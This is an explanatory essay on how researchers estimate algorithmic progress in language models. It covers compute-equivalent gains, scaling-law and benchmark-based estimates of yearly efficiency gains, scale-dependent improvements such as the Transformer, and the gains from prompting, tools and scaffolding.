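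They also split the improvement in perplexity between its causes. Each factor's share depends on the order in which we change the factors in the formula, so they used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages over the possible orders. From a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, larger models account for 49 per cent of the improvement, more text for 32, more efficient use of data for 17 and more efficient use of parameters for 2. From a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3, the two efficiency terms account for only 7 per cent. Across all the pairs they compared, scale accounts for 60 to 95 per cent.

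The share of algorithms fell because developers began to increase compute much faster around 2018. When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate of algorithmic progress to change in a given year, they found no clear drop after the arrival of the Transformer. The Transformer itself has an estimated CEG of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The 7.2 estimate is equivalent to nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the average rate.

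The split of 17 per cent against 2 is consistent with Millidge's view that most of the progress is in the data, though Epoch AI considers it weak evidence because the intervals are very wide and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reverse it. The fit also cannot distinguish better text from better use of the same text.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

Perplexity on Wikipedia articles is a poor guide to whether a model can fix software, and the 2024 data end before reasoning models appeared. Benchmarks test more useful abilities, but models tend to reach the top of a new one within a year or two, which makes the records short. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore join 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They give each model *m* a capability *q* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *d* and a steepness *s*, and fit

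$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(s_b\,(q_m - d_b)\big)$$

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Two models that never took the same test become comparable through other models that link their tests. The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models. On the resulting scale GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models gain about 0.55 units a year.

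To get from capability to a compute multiplier, they assume

$$q = k \ln C + a$$

where *C* is training compute and *a* stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. First they estimate *k* within families of models that a company trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Three families had enough data (Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each), and the average *k* is 0.168. Then they hold *k* fixed, calculate *a* for every model and look at how it rises among the most capable models, leaving out distilled ones. It rises by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed falls by a factor of

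$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The rate is sensitive to the slope *k*, which is in the denominator of an exponent. It is fourfold a year with the Llama 2 slope of 0.20 and twentyfold with the Llama 3.1 slope of 0.12. The confidence intervals for the three families together run from 1-fold to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues say they don't know why the Llama 3.1 slope is so much lower, but they keep it because they have no strong reason to exclude it.

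Overtraining makes this puzzle worse. Meta trained the 8-billion and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the small one is much further from compute-optimal. The larger model took about 50 times more physical FLOP, but it has about 260 times more effective compute relative to compute-optimal training, according to the re-fitted Chinchilla constants. If we measure the slope in that unit, it is about 30 per cent lower still, and the implied rate of algorithmic progress is even faster than twentyfold.

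There are other ways to treat the same data:

- Fitting one slope through all models with known compute gives *k* = 0.22 and a rate of only 2.7-fold. This slope is probably too steep, because newer models have both more compute and better algorithms.
- Regressing capability on compute and release date together gives 20-fold, with an interval of 7 to 40.
- Following the least compute needed within narrow bands of capability gives anything from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold.

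Ho and colleagues trust their main result slightly more than the last of these, and one case shows why. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold reduction were repeated every month, it would compound to a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, a year.

Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) mainly uses the record-setter method. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models from 2023 to 2025. At five-point intervals on the index, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached that score with record-low compute. At 30 points, for example, the compute needed fell 17-fold per year, based on five models from December 2024 to September 2025.

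The median across all levels is 16-fold. The 60 in the title, more exactly 57, is a mean of the slopes with subjective weights. The level at 45 points raises it a lot, because six models released within seven months imply a fall of 30,000-fold a year there. Without that level, the weighted mean is about 25-fold, so the median is the better summary. Scher also took the earlier literature into account and expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

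These rates measure what Scher calls catch-up, which is how quickly other models reach an existing level of capability with less compute. They do not measure how far better algorithms would raise the frontier if compute stayed the same, which, unlike catch-up, cannot be observed directly. Catch-up can be faster than algorithmic progress at the frontier, because followers can distil the leading model and already know that the goal is reachable. It could also be slower, if returns to compute at the frontier diminish so steeply that an algorithmic gain there replaces an enormous amount of compute.

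Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) obtained a rate of about 3.5-fold as a by-product of a forecasting model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure performance by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI's best guess, from 2026, is tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. This estimate covers all training compute, and its author says the number might change from one day to the next.

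| Estimate | Training stage | Data | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | Perplexity, 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8–6.3 (95%); 1.5–64 in the later version |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), family slopes | Mostly pretraining | 38 benchmarks, 179 models | 6-fold | 1–50 across families |
| Same, one slope for all models | Mostly pretraining | Same | 2.7-fold | 1.1–6.5 (95%) |
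| Same, regression on compute and date | Mostly pretraining | Same | 20-fold | 7–40 (95%) |
| Same, bands of capability | Mostly pretraining | Same | 10-fold (median) | 2–400 across bands |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | Time horizons, 2019–2025 | 3.5-fold | 1.9–37 (95%) |
| Scher | Mostly pretraining | Intelligence Index, 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median) | 2–30,000 across levels |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | Judgement from the literature | 10-fold | 2–50 (80%) |

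Different approaches put algorithmic progress at "several times per year", and Epoch AI takes their agreement as a sign that the rate really is that fast. It also makes a comparison that needs little statistics, between GPT-3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. The two used about as much training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, and the gap corresponds to a rate of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

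The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the 2025 estimates all rely on Epoch AI's database of training compute, and two of them take their slopes partly from Llama 3.1. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes one figure based on another kind of data, from the 2025 paper *Price of Progress*. That paper divides the fall in the price of using open models by the fall in hardware prices and gets about threefold a year. But this figure concerns the cost of running a model of a given quality, which can fall for reasons unrelated to training.

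### Missing data and targeted benchmarks

The companies with the best models mostly do not publish their training compute. Scher's data therefore leave out OpenAI's o1, which reached the level of xAI's Grok 3 earlier and may have used less compute. If it did, Grok 3 would not have set a record, and the line at that level would be less steep. A critic in the comments on Scher's essay suspected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which many people regard as inefficient, accounted for the whole result. Scher repeated the analysis without them, and the median stayed at 16-fold while the weighted mean fell to 44-fold. The critic withdrew the claim and, when pressed for a forecast, predicted that the compute needed to reach a given level would fall 13-fold over the next year.

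Developers may also train models for the benchmarks. If this raises later models' scores without improving their other abilities, the estimated saving in compute is too large. Ho and colleagues (2025) checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which at least one leading laboratory had reported results with benchmarks on which none had. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the first group. At their average slope, this equals a one-time factor of two in compute. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test included only 19 benchmarks, and a laboratory can prepare for a type of question without reporting a score on it. The result makes it unlikely that training for benchmarks explains most of a sixfold yearly rate, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution.

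### Unequal laboratories

A deeper problem with the fitted-law method is that it wrongly assumes everyone who trains a model in a given year has equally good software. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this assumption can make the estimated rate of algorithmic progress too high or too low.

Suppose for simplicity that only the data term matters. Let ε measure how much better a laboratory's software is than the average for that year. The loss then follows

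$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta g_D t - \beta\varepsilon$$

The researcher observes *L*, *D* and *t* but not ε, so must leave out the last term. This does not bias the estimates if ε is unrelated to *D*. But laboratories choose how much text to train on after seeing how good their methods are. If those with better software also use more text, the fit attributes part of the software's effect to the text. The estimate of β is then too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. If laboratories with better software use less text because they can outperform competitors without more, both errors are reversed.

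Software quality and dataset size could plausibly be correlated in either direction. Large datasets and good data engineering tend to go together, but a company that only wants the best product on the market has no reason to scale further once it is ahead. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true progress rate of 45 per cent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 per cent when software quality had a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of dataset size, and 93 per cent when the correlation was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

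One comparison hints that the estimated rate of progress is too high. The data exponent β is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithms fixed, but Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate it at about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by β, Whitfill tentatively concludes that their rate may be nine times too high. Dividing it by nine would raise the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years, and the compute needed would fall by only about 11 per cent a year. Epoch AI's essay, by a co-author of the 2024 study, calls this a potentially devastating rebuttal.

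The ninefold figure is probably too pessimistic. The experimental law includes an irreducible loss, and the 2024 formula does not. Without that floor, the parameter and data terms have to account for even a perfect model's loss, so they seem to shrink more slowly and the fitted exponents are smaller. The estimated yearly improvement is smaller by about the same proportion, so the ratio between the two is almost unchanged. Dividing the 2024 formula's yearly improvement by the experimental exponent, 0.37, mixes the two formulas. Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the scale of the models in their dataset, and Whitfill also warns that the two studies could differ for many reasons. The objection still applies, since nobody knows how software quality and compute are related across laboratories.

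The family slopes of 2025 partly avoid the problem. Within one Llama family the recipe stays the same, so better software at the larger sizes cannot inflate the slope. But the slope is then estimated from only twelve models from one company, and their results differ enough to change the answer from fourfold to twentyfold. Whitfill would prefer to run experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Failing that, a researcher could look for an outside event that changed how much compute laboratories had without changing their algorithms.

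### Why post-training is mostly missing

The 2024 study excludes post-training by design, and perplexity would miss much of post-training's benefit anyway. The benchmark-based studies capture the higher scores that post-training brings, but they compare those scores with compute figures that cover mostly pretraining, because developers publish so little about the rest.

This mismatch can inflate the measured rate of progress. Suppose that within a year developers go from using no reinforcement learning to spending as much compute on it as on pretraining, and that better algorithms cut the total compute needed threefold. A database that counts only pretraining will show a sixfold fall, because pretraining is now only half of the total. The extra factor of two comes from the uncounted reinforcement learning compute.

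Reasoning models use more compute each time they answer, and this compute also goes uncounted. Scher compared these models to the Transformer, as a new method whose benefits belong in the measurement. The critic replied that training compute used to be a fair proxy for the total compute a given ability requires, but that this stops being true once a developer can get part of the ability by using more compute when the model runs.

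Epoch AI lists only one yearly rate for gains from post-training. The rate is threefold and comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing the risks of its models. Anthropic calls it an informal estimate and gives no reasoning for it.

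## Why the multiplier changes with scale and baseline

Some improvements to training methods save a larger or smaller factor of compute as runs grow, so their compute-equivalent gain (CEG) depends on the size of the run. Researchers call these scale-dependent improvements. Using a yearly rate of algorithmic progress means assuming that a better method saves the same factor in a small run as in a large one.

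### Two recipes with different slopes

Suppose a laboratory trains models on the same text with an old recipe and a new one, and that with each recipe the avoidable loss falls as a power of compute:

$$L_0 = E + a_0 C^{-\gamma_0}, \qquad L_1 = E + a_1 C^{-\gamma_1}$$

The floor *E* is the same for both because it belongs to the text. As before, *C′* is the compute that the old recipe needs to match the new one at *C*. Setting $a_0 C'^{-\gamma_0}$ equal to $a_1 C^{-\gamma_1}$ and solving for *C′/C* gives

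$$\text{CEG}(C) = \left(\frac{a_0}{a_1}\right)^{1/\gamma_0} C^{\,r-1}, \qquad r = \frac{\gamma_1}{\gamma_0}$$

If the exponents are equal, *r* is 1, *C* drops out and the CEG is the same at every scale. Otherwise, the CEG varies as a power of compute. At *r* = 1.4, ten times more compute multiplies the CEG by 10^0.4, or about 2.5, so a method with a CEG of 6 in a small experiment has a CEG of about 240 in a run 10,000 times larger. If *r* is below 1, the CEG shrinks as compute grows, and beyond some scale the old recipe is better.

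Ho and colleagues (2025) model capability, estimated from benchmark scores, as *k* ln *C* + *a*, where *C* is training compute, and attribute all algorithmic progress to a rising *a*. They note that *k* may have risen instead, in which case the compute saving would also depend on scale. They left this for future work because testing it would require frontier-quality models trained at very different scales.

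### Where the 22,000-fold gain came from

The best evidence that slopes did change is in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. They tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study of language models estimated for roughly the previous decade.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or revert one component at a time. Starting from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they put back an older component, retuned the learning rate and recorded how much more compute the model took to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach. The newer components saved little:

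- Normalising the numbers inside the network before each layer instead of after it saved a factor of 1.87.
- The Adam optimiser, a rule for updating the parameters, saved 1.67 compared with plain gradient descent.
- Rotary encoding, which represents the position of each token, saved 1.44.
- A newer activation function saved 1.17, and better learning-rate schedules saved less than 5 per cent.

Multiplying the gains measured for separate components overstates their total gain. Reverting four components together reduced compute efficiency by a factor of 1.33, while the losses from reverting each one separately multiply to 3.55. This may be because an old component works worse in a new design than in its original one.

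Moving from an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory) to the modern Transformer gave a 6.3-fold gain at this loss. For improvements they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from the literature of about 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by 6.3 gives 60, which is more than 350 times smaller than 22,000.

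They then trained both architectures at eight sizes, in runs of about 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP. The Transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, which gives an *r* of about 1.42 in the formula above. Scale barely changed the gap between the modern Transformer and a 2017-style one, or the gap between Adam and plain gradient descent.

The other scale-dependent change was the switch to Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into a larger model and comparatively little into more text. Under their rule the data term of the loss shrinks slowly, so the rule wastes more and more compute as runs grow. The two rules give nearly the same split in the range that Kaplan's team tested and diverge above it.

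Gundlach and colleagues put the 2023 frontier at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. At that scale, their extrapolation gives a factor of 725 for the Transformer, 3.7 for the Chinchilla switch and 2.6 for everything else, making the total multiplier about 6,930. For 2025, at around 10^23 FLOP, the total is 21,400. The Transformer contributes a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla switch nearly 10, so together they supply 3.9 of the 4.3 orders of magnitude, or 91 per cent.

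A revised version of the paper reports slightly larger measured gains, 7.9-fold rising to 29-fold, but a smaller total. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the total is now 3,360-fold, and the two changes account for 88 per cent of it on the same logarithmic scale.

"Frontier" here means the trend line through notable models. GPT-4 used over a thousand times more compute than the line gives for 2023. With an *r* of 1.42, using GPT-4 as the frontier instead would make the gain over an LSTM about 20 times larger.

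### How far to trust the extrapolation

The claim that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is much easier to believe than the estimated total gain, because the experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP while the conclusion is about 10^23. Epoch AI objects that the relationship between scale and advantage might change over those five orders of magnitude.

The LSTM runs stop even earlier, below 10^17 FLOP, and the fits use only points from 10^16 FLOP upwards, so the LSTM's slope is based on less than one order of magnitude of compute. An LSTM that needs 26 times the compute of a 3 × 10^16 FLOP Transformer would use about 8 × 10^17 FLOP. That is more than any of the LSTM runs used, so even the 26 seems to be extrapolated from the fitted line.

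Small errors in the gains grow quickly along such a line. The line through the gains of 6.3 and 26 reaches about 14,000 at 10^23 FLOP. With a second gain of 18 instead of 26, it would reach about 1,900, and with 37, about 92,000. The revised paper gives two sensitivity ranges for its total, 485 to 35,860 and 17 to 2.16 million.

Tuning could also explain part of the slope. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. In one of their small LSTMs, the loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9 when they stopped using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. If a similar fix helps large LSTMs most, the true gap between LSTMs and Transformers widens more slowly with scale than the measured one.

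*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough check at larger scale by comparing the original Transformers with the translation systems they replaced. The smaller Transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, against 7.7 × 10^19 for the older system, a 23-fold gain. The larger one used 2.3 × 10^19, against 1.2 × 10^21, a 52-fold gain. The rise from 23 to 52 is almost exactly what an *r* of 1.42 implies. The match may be luck, since the older system in the second comparison combined several models, which is an inefficient use of compute. Both gains are below the 91-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for 2017.

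The Chinchilla figure seems to overstate what developers gained, because it assumes they had followed the older advice exactly. Gopher was trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP before the switch, and by the re-fitted constants, a compute-optimal run could match it with about half that compute. That is a gain of about 2, while the calculation gives nearly 10 at a smaller scale.

### Gains that grow and gains that shrink

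Sanderson and colleagues call an improvement compute-dependent if its main benefit appears only with more compute, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale. Going by published results, they class the biggest gains, from the Transformer (a CEG of 20 to 50) and mixture-of-experts (7 to 11), as compute-dependent. They class layer normalisation and rotary encoding, at about 1.7 each, as compute-independent.

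They tested this classification by training GPT-2-style models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. Multi-query and sparse attention, which they had classed as compute-dependent, both simplify the step in which a Transformer compares tokens. FlashAttention, which they had classed as compute-independent, leaves the result of that step unchanged but uses the chip's memory more efficiently.

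| Change | CEG at 50 million parameters | CEG at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Even the combined gain from the supposedly independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, although Sanderson and colleagues take these results as support for their two categories. By the study's own definition, the CEGs in the first two rows should also be above 1 at the larger size, not below it, because both kinds of attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified model (3.535 and 3.418, against 3.542). The experiment provides little evidence about large runs in any case, since it used only two model sizes and a twelfth of the usual training length.

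Better evidence that gains shrink with scale comes from optimisers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimisers on models from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimisers were 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW, the standard one. Against a carefully tuned AdamW, the best were 1.4 times faster on the smallest models but only 1.1 times faster on the largest. Comparing optimisers partway through a run can also mislead, because their ranking may change as the learning rate falls.

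Mixture-of-experts models seem to go the other way. In the formula of Tian and colleagues, the gain over a dense model is the share of active parameters raised to an exponent that changes with the logarithm of compute. For a fixed share, the gain is then a power of compute, as in the algebra above. They predict a gain of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP with 3.1 per cent of parameters active.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses this result to argue that Gundlach and colleagues understate their own case by counting mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of 2. It also cites a scaling law that gives a 20-fold gain at only 10^20 FLOP. The two laws give very different gains, but in both the gain grows with compute. The benefit of filtering the training text may instead shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites a paper that claims filtering helps when compute is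 scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

### Algorithmic progress without new algorithms

Imagine that every laboratory had stopped inventing things once it had the Transformer, and had only bought more chips. If compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the CEG relative to an LSTM grows by

$$g^{\,r-1}$$

a year, with no new idea behind it. Frontier compute has grown about 4.2-fold a year. With an *r* of 1.42 the CEG would rise by about 80 per cent a year, and Gundlach and colleagues give 63 per cent.

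The fitted-law method would count this as steady algorithmic progress, because it uses the same exponents for all models and lets efficiency improve over time. Compute also rose over time, so the fit cannot easily separate the effect of new methods from a widening gap between two old ones.

Forethought shows how much this matters by holding compute fixed. Along the growing compute frontier, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the Transformer. These figures come from the paper's first version, so the exact ratio is doubtful, but the two gains would still differ as long as the Transformer has the steeper curve.

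Scale-dependence does not explain all measured progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates progress at 2.23-fold a year in its first version, well below Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold. Better training text may account for part of the difference.

This dependence on scale affects who benefits from an invention. If a method helps the largest runs most, a company with a small budget gets only the smaller gain, and may overlook the method because a small test can show little or no benefit. Large laboratories deal with this by testing in stages. Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, whom Sanderson and colleagues quote, describes picking ideas that work at small scale, trying them at medium scale and then moving those that still work into larger experiments. A method that helps only large models would still fail at the first stage.

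More compute also makes scale-dependent methods easier to find. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the Transformer before 2026. Even a badly built one would then beat an LSTM by perhaps 100-fold, compared with 1,000-fold for a good one, and nobody could miss the improvement. If so, some inventions that look like the product of clever research depended on budgets large enough to reveal them.

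### Large in the old units, small in the new

The choice of reference recipe matters as much as the choice of scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that for a series of ever-larger Transformers, all with mixture-of-experts, CEG relative to an LSTM grows year after year. Relative to a dense Transformer, the same models' CEG stays at 2, if we accept the paper's constant factor, so the rate of progress is zero.

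The algebra gives the conversion between the two units. A new-recipe run with compute *C* matches an old-recipe run with compute proportional to $C^r$. An improvement that multiplies effective compute by *m* in the new recipe's units therefore multiplies it by

$$m^r$$

in the old recipe's units. With the Transformer's *r* of 1.42, a later doubling of efficiency counts as a factor of 2.7 when measured against LSTMs.

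When the change is more radical, the two units give very different answers. Suppose a new paradigm makes each doubling of compute worth as much as a thousandfold increase is worth today, so that *r* is about 10. Over the following years, researchers improve its algorithms by a factor of 100. This is a modest gain of two orders of magnitude in the new paradigm's units, but it is twenty orders of magnitude in today's units, or twenty years of progress if effective compute grows tenfold a year.

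Effective compute is defined by the compute a reference recipe would need to match a given level of capability, so a large gain in capabilities must raise it a lot only while the old recipe stays the reference. Comparing the new paradigm with past progress requires the old recipe as the reference, but predicting how much the next doubling of compute will improve capabilities requires the new one. If no amount of compute would bring the old recipe to the new level, effective compute has no finite value in the old units. The same problem arises when reinforcement learning recipes have different ceilings.

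### What a CEG claim has to specify

The claim that "the Transformer is worth a factor of six" is therefore incomplete. A complete version would be that a Transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 on a particular collection of web text with 10^15 FLOP, while a one-layer LSTM, tuned with equal effort, needs 6.3 times as much compute to reach the same loss. This version includes the reference recipe, how carefully it was tuned, the measure and level of performance, and the compute at which the comparison holds. If the number comes from a fitted curve, the claim should also include the range of the experiments used to fit it.

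Multipliers for rotary encoding are hard to compare without the model size, baseline and test used to measure them. Published and measured gains include 1.1 to 1.3, 1.35, 1.44, 1.7 and 1.87. The experiments differ in all three respects, so the numbers do not necessarily contradict one another, but none of them holds for rotary encoding in general.

Anyone reporting a multiplier must also state which resource the method saves. FlashAttention has a CEG of about 1 when measured in FLOP, but it cut the training time of Sanderson and colleagues' larger model from 484 minutes to 320. For a yearly rate, they must also state whether compute stayed fixed over the period or grew with the frontier.

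## Pricing the gains from unlocking latent ability

A language model asked for only the answer to a long arithmetic problem may well get it wrong, but the same model may get it right if asked to show every step. Unhobbling means making changes like this one, which take relatively few resources and let a model use ability it already has.

A better learning algorithm yields more capability per FLOP of training, so it helps only when someone trains a new model. Unhobbling improves a finished model, either without changing its parameters or by adjusting them with a little extra training, and people outside the company that built the model can often do it. A model's effective compute can therefore rise after its release while its physical training compute barely changes.

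### A price list

Davidson and colleagues, who defined the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), did so to compare techniques of this kind. They reviewed fourteen examples, which they call post-training enhancements, and sorted them into five kinds:

- Tools: a developer trains the model to use a calculator, a search engine or a web browser.
- Prompting: the user changes the input, for example by adding solved examples or by asking for a chain of thought, meaning written-out intermediate steps.
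- Scaffolding: a program runs the model many times, splits the task into parts, stores notes and passes text between copies. Developers build AI agents this way.
- Solution selection: the model produces many candidate answers, and a vote or a second model picks one.
- Data generation: a developer produces better text for fine-tuning, sometimes with a model's help.

They ran no experiments of their own and took the scores from the papers that had introduced each technique. Most of the CEGs are above 5 and many are above 20. Here are some of them, with their costs:

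| Enhancement | Kind | CEG | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple of the original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model trained to use five tools | Tools | 1 to over 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Prompting | 2 to over 26 | None | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | Prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | Up to 10 |
| LATS, an agent program | Scaffolding | Over 10 on programming | None | 80 |
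| Verifier that picks from 100 answers | Solution selection | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science papers | Data generation | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | 1 |

The one-time compute needed for an enhancement is usually below 1 per cent of the original training compute, which is why the gains seem to require few resources. But this figure excludes labour. One enhancement in the review needed people to judge 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take more than a thousand hours at five seconds each.

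The compute needed to run a model can also be large. With the verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters does better than one with 175 billion, but it has to write 100 answers to each question and then rate each answer. Those 200 runs take about seven times as much compute as one run of the larger model. The verifier therefore reduces total compute for a developer who has only a few questions to answer, but increases it for one who has billions.

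The list also includes methods other than unhobbling. Unlike asking for intermediate steps, training on science papers for another tenth of the original compute surely adds knowledge to the model. Another item, with a CEG of about 10, is distillation, in which a small model is fine-tuned on explanations written by a larger one.

### From raw scores to a multiplier

Most of the figures are lower bounds. Davidson and colleagues looked for a small model with the enhancement that outperformed a larger model without it, preferably from the same family. The CEG is at least the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's.

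These bounds depend on which model sizes each company trained. The verifier and the solved examples are both listed as "over 26" because both comparisons use GPT-3's largest version and a smaller version trained with about 26 times less compute. A true gain of 30 and one of 300 could both appear as "over 26". The 9s and 67s come from PaLM, a Google model with versions of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

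With enough scores, it is possible to estimate the CEG itself. One of their cases compares two ways of training a verifier for mathematics. The older way rewards the verifier for predicting whether a solution's final answer is correct. The newer way uses people's judgements of every step, so a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning no longer counts as good. The calculation has three steps:

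1. With the older verifier, the smaller model solves 52 per cent of the problems, and a model with about 200 times more pretraining compute solves 72 per cent. An order of magnitude of compute therefore buys 20/log₁₀(200), or 8.7 points.
2. The newer verifier adds about 8 points to the smaller model's score.
3. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the CEG is

$$10^{8/8.7} = 200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

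This is a fairly safe use of the formula, because the 8-point gain lies within the 20-point range between the two models. The result is still sensitive to small errors in the scores. A gain of 6 points would give a CEG of 5, and a gain of 10 points would give 14.

The same formula gives a CEG of about 400 for LATS on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. GPT-4 scores 15 points more than GPT-3.5, and Davidson and colleagues assume that it took ten times as much compute. LATS scores 39 points more than an earlier agent program, so the CEG is 10^(39/15). That gain is well over twice the gap between the two models, the line is fitted to those two models alone, and the compute of both is a guess. If an order of magnitude were worth 20 points instead of 15, the CEG would be about 90. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain and leave it out of their summary table.

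### Why the prices do not carry over

An enhancement's CEG holds only for the task used to measure it. Toolformer beats a model with 20 times its training compute on factual and mathematical questions, but barely improves at translation even though one of its tools is a translator. Giving a model a searchable store of text has a CEG of 43 for predicting Wikipedia articles, but almost no effect on predicting two other text collections.

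Some of the variation comes from the reference curve. Fitted lines put the CEG of the cleaned science papers at 1,700 on a hard mathematics benchmark and 5 on an easier one. When the model also answers by majority vote, the figures become 1.2 million and 6. A CEG in the millions mostly means that the fitted line has a shallow slope, so these figures don't show that voting multiplies effective compute by 700 in one kind of mathematics and 1.2 in another. Davidson and colleagues regard the highest of these estimates as implausible.

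The two estimates for chain of thought show how much the choice of data matters. On mathematical word problems, PaLM with 62 billion parameters gains more from writing out its steps than from growing to 540 billion, which gives a CEG of about 9. A second estimate used a different family of models on eight mostly non-mathematical benchmarks, and the CEG was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of them. (On the eighth it was a meaningless 0.05, because without chain of thought the larger model did worse than the smaller one.) The estimates differ partly because of the tasks chosen and partly because the largest PaLM model was trained on too little text for its size, which made it easy to beat.

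The published figures are probably biased upward for the same reasons. Researchers who introduce a technique tend to choose benchmarks on which it does well, and are more likely to compare it with a larger model if the comparison makes the technique look good. When a benchmark had several pairs of models to choose from, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the pair with the highest CEG.

Multiplying the CEGs of two enhancements can overstate or understate their combined gain. The product may be too high if both correct the same mistakes. A calculator and a majority vote both remove arithmetic slips, so a model that already has the calculator should gain less from voting. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish in this way, but had too little data to check. In one of their cases, DeepMind's AlphaCode, the developers added six techniques one after another. The share of programming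 problems solved rose from 6.7 to 12.2 per cent, though three of the six additions lowered it slightly. The product may be too low if one enhancement depends on another. For example, producing a hundred answers is of little use without a good way to choose among them.

The highest figure in the review's summary table, over 3,900 for OpenAI's InstructGPT at following instructions, is the product of a factor of 30 for training on human demonstrations and a factor of 130 for reinforcement learning (RL) from human preferences. The largest model in the comparison had only about 130 times as many parameters as the smallest, so comparing two of the models could not have shown a gain of 3,900 directly.

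Some enhancements help little until a model is large enough. Small versions of Toolformer did not learn to use their tools well, and small versions of GPT-3 gained little from solved examples. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is about 1 below that size and may keep growing above it. A bigger pretraining run can therefore make old enhancements more valuable, and it is then unclear whether to credit the pretraining or the enhancement.

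The CEG is undefined for many agents. No bare language model can run a chemistry experiment or play Minecraft, whatever its training compute, so there is no *C′* to estimate. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent program with another instead, which gives a finite number but changes the reference recipe.

The gain from an enhancement can also shrink once models do the same thing by default. Chain of thought has a CEG of 9 relative to models that answer directly, but reasoning models already write out their steps without being asked, so the prompt should add little. A forecaster who applies the factor of 9 to a reasoning model counts the gain twice.

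### Forecasting the gains

Eli and Joel tried to turn the 2023 figures into a yearly trend as part of risk assessment work at SaferAI. They reasoned that the danger from a leaked or openly released model depends on what people will be able to add to it later. Anthropic's safety policy leaves a margin for the same reason. Eli and Joel describe their rates as very rough, and mainly conclude that the existing data are insufficient and someone needs to run experiments.

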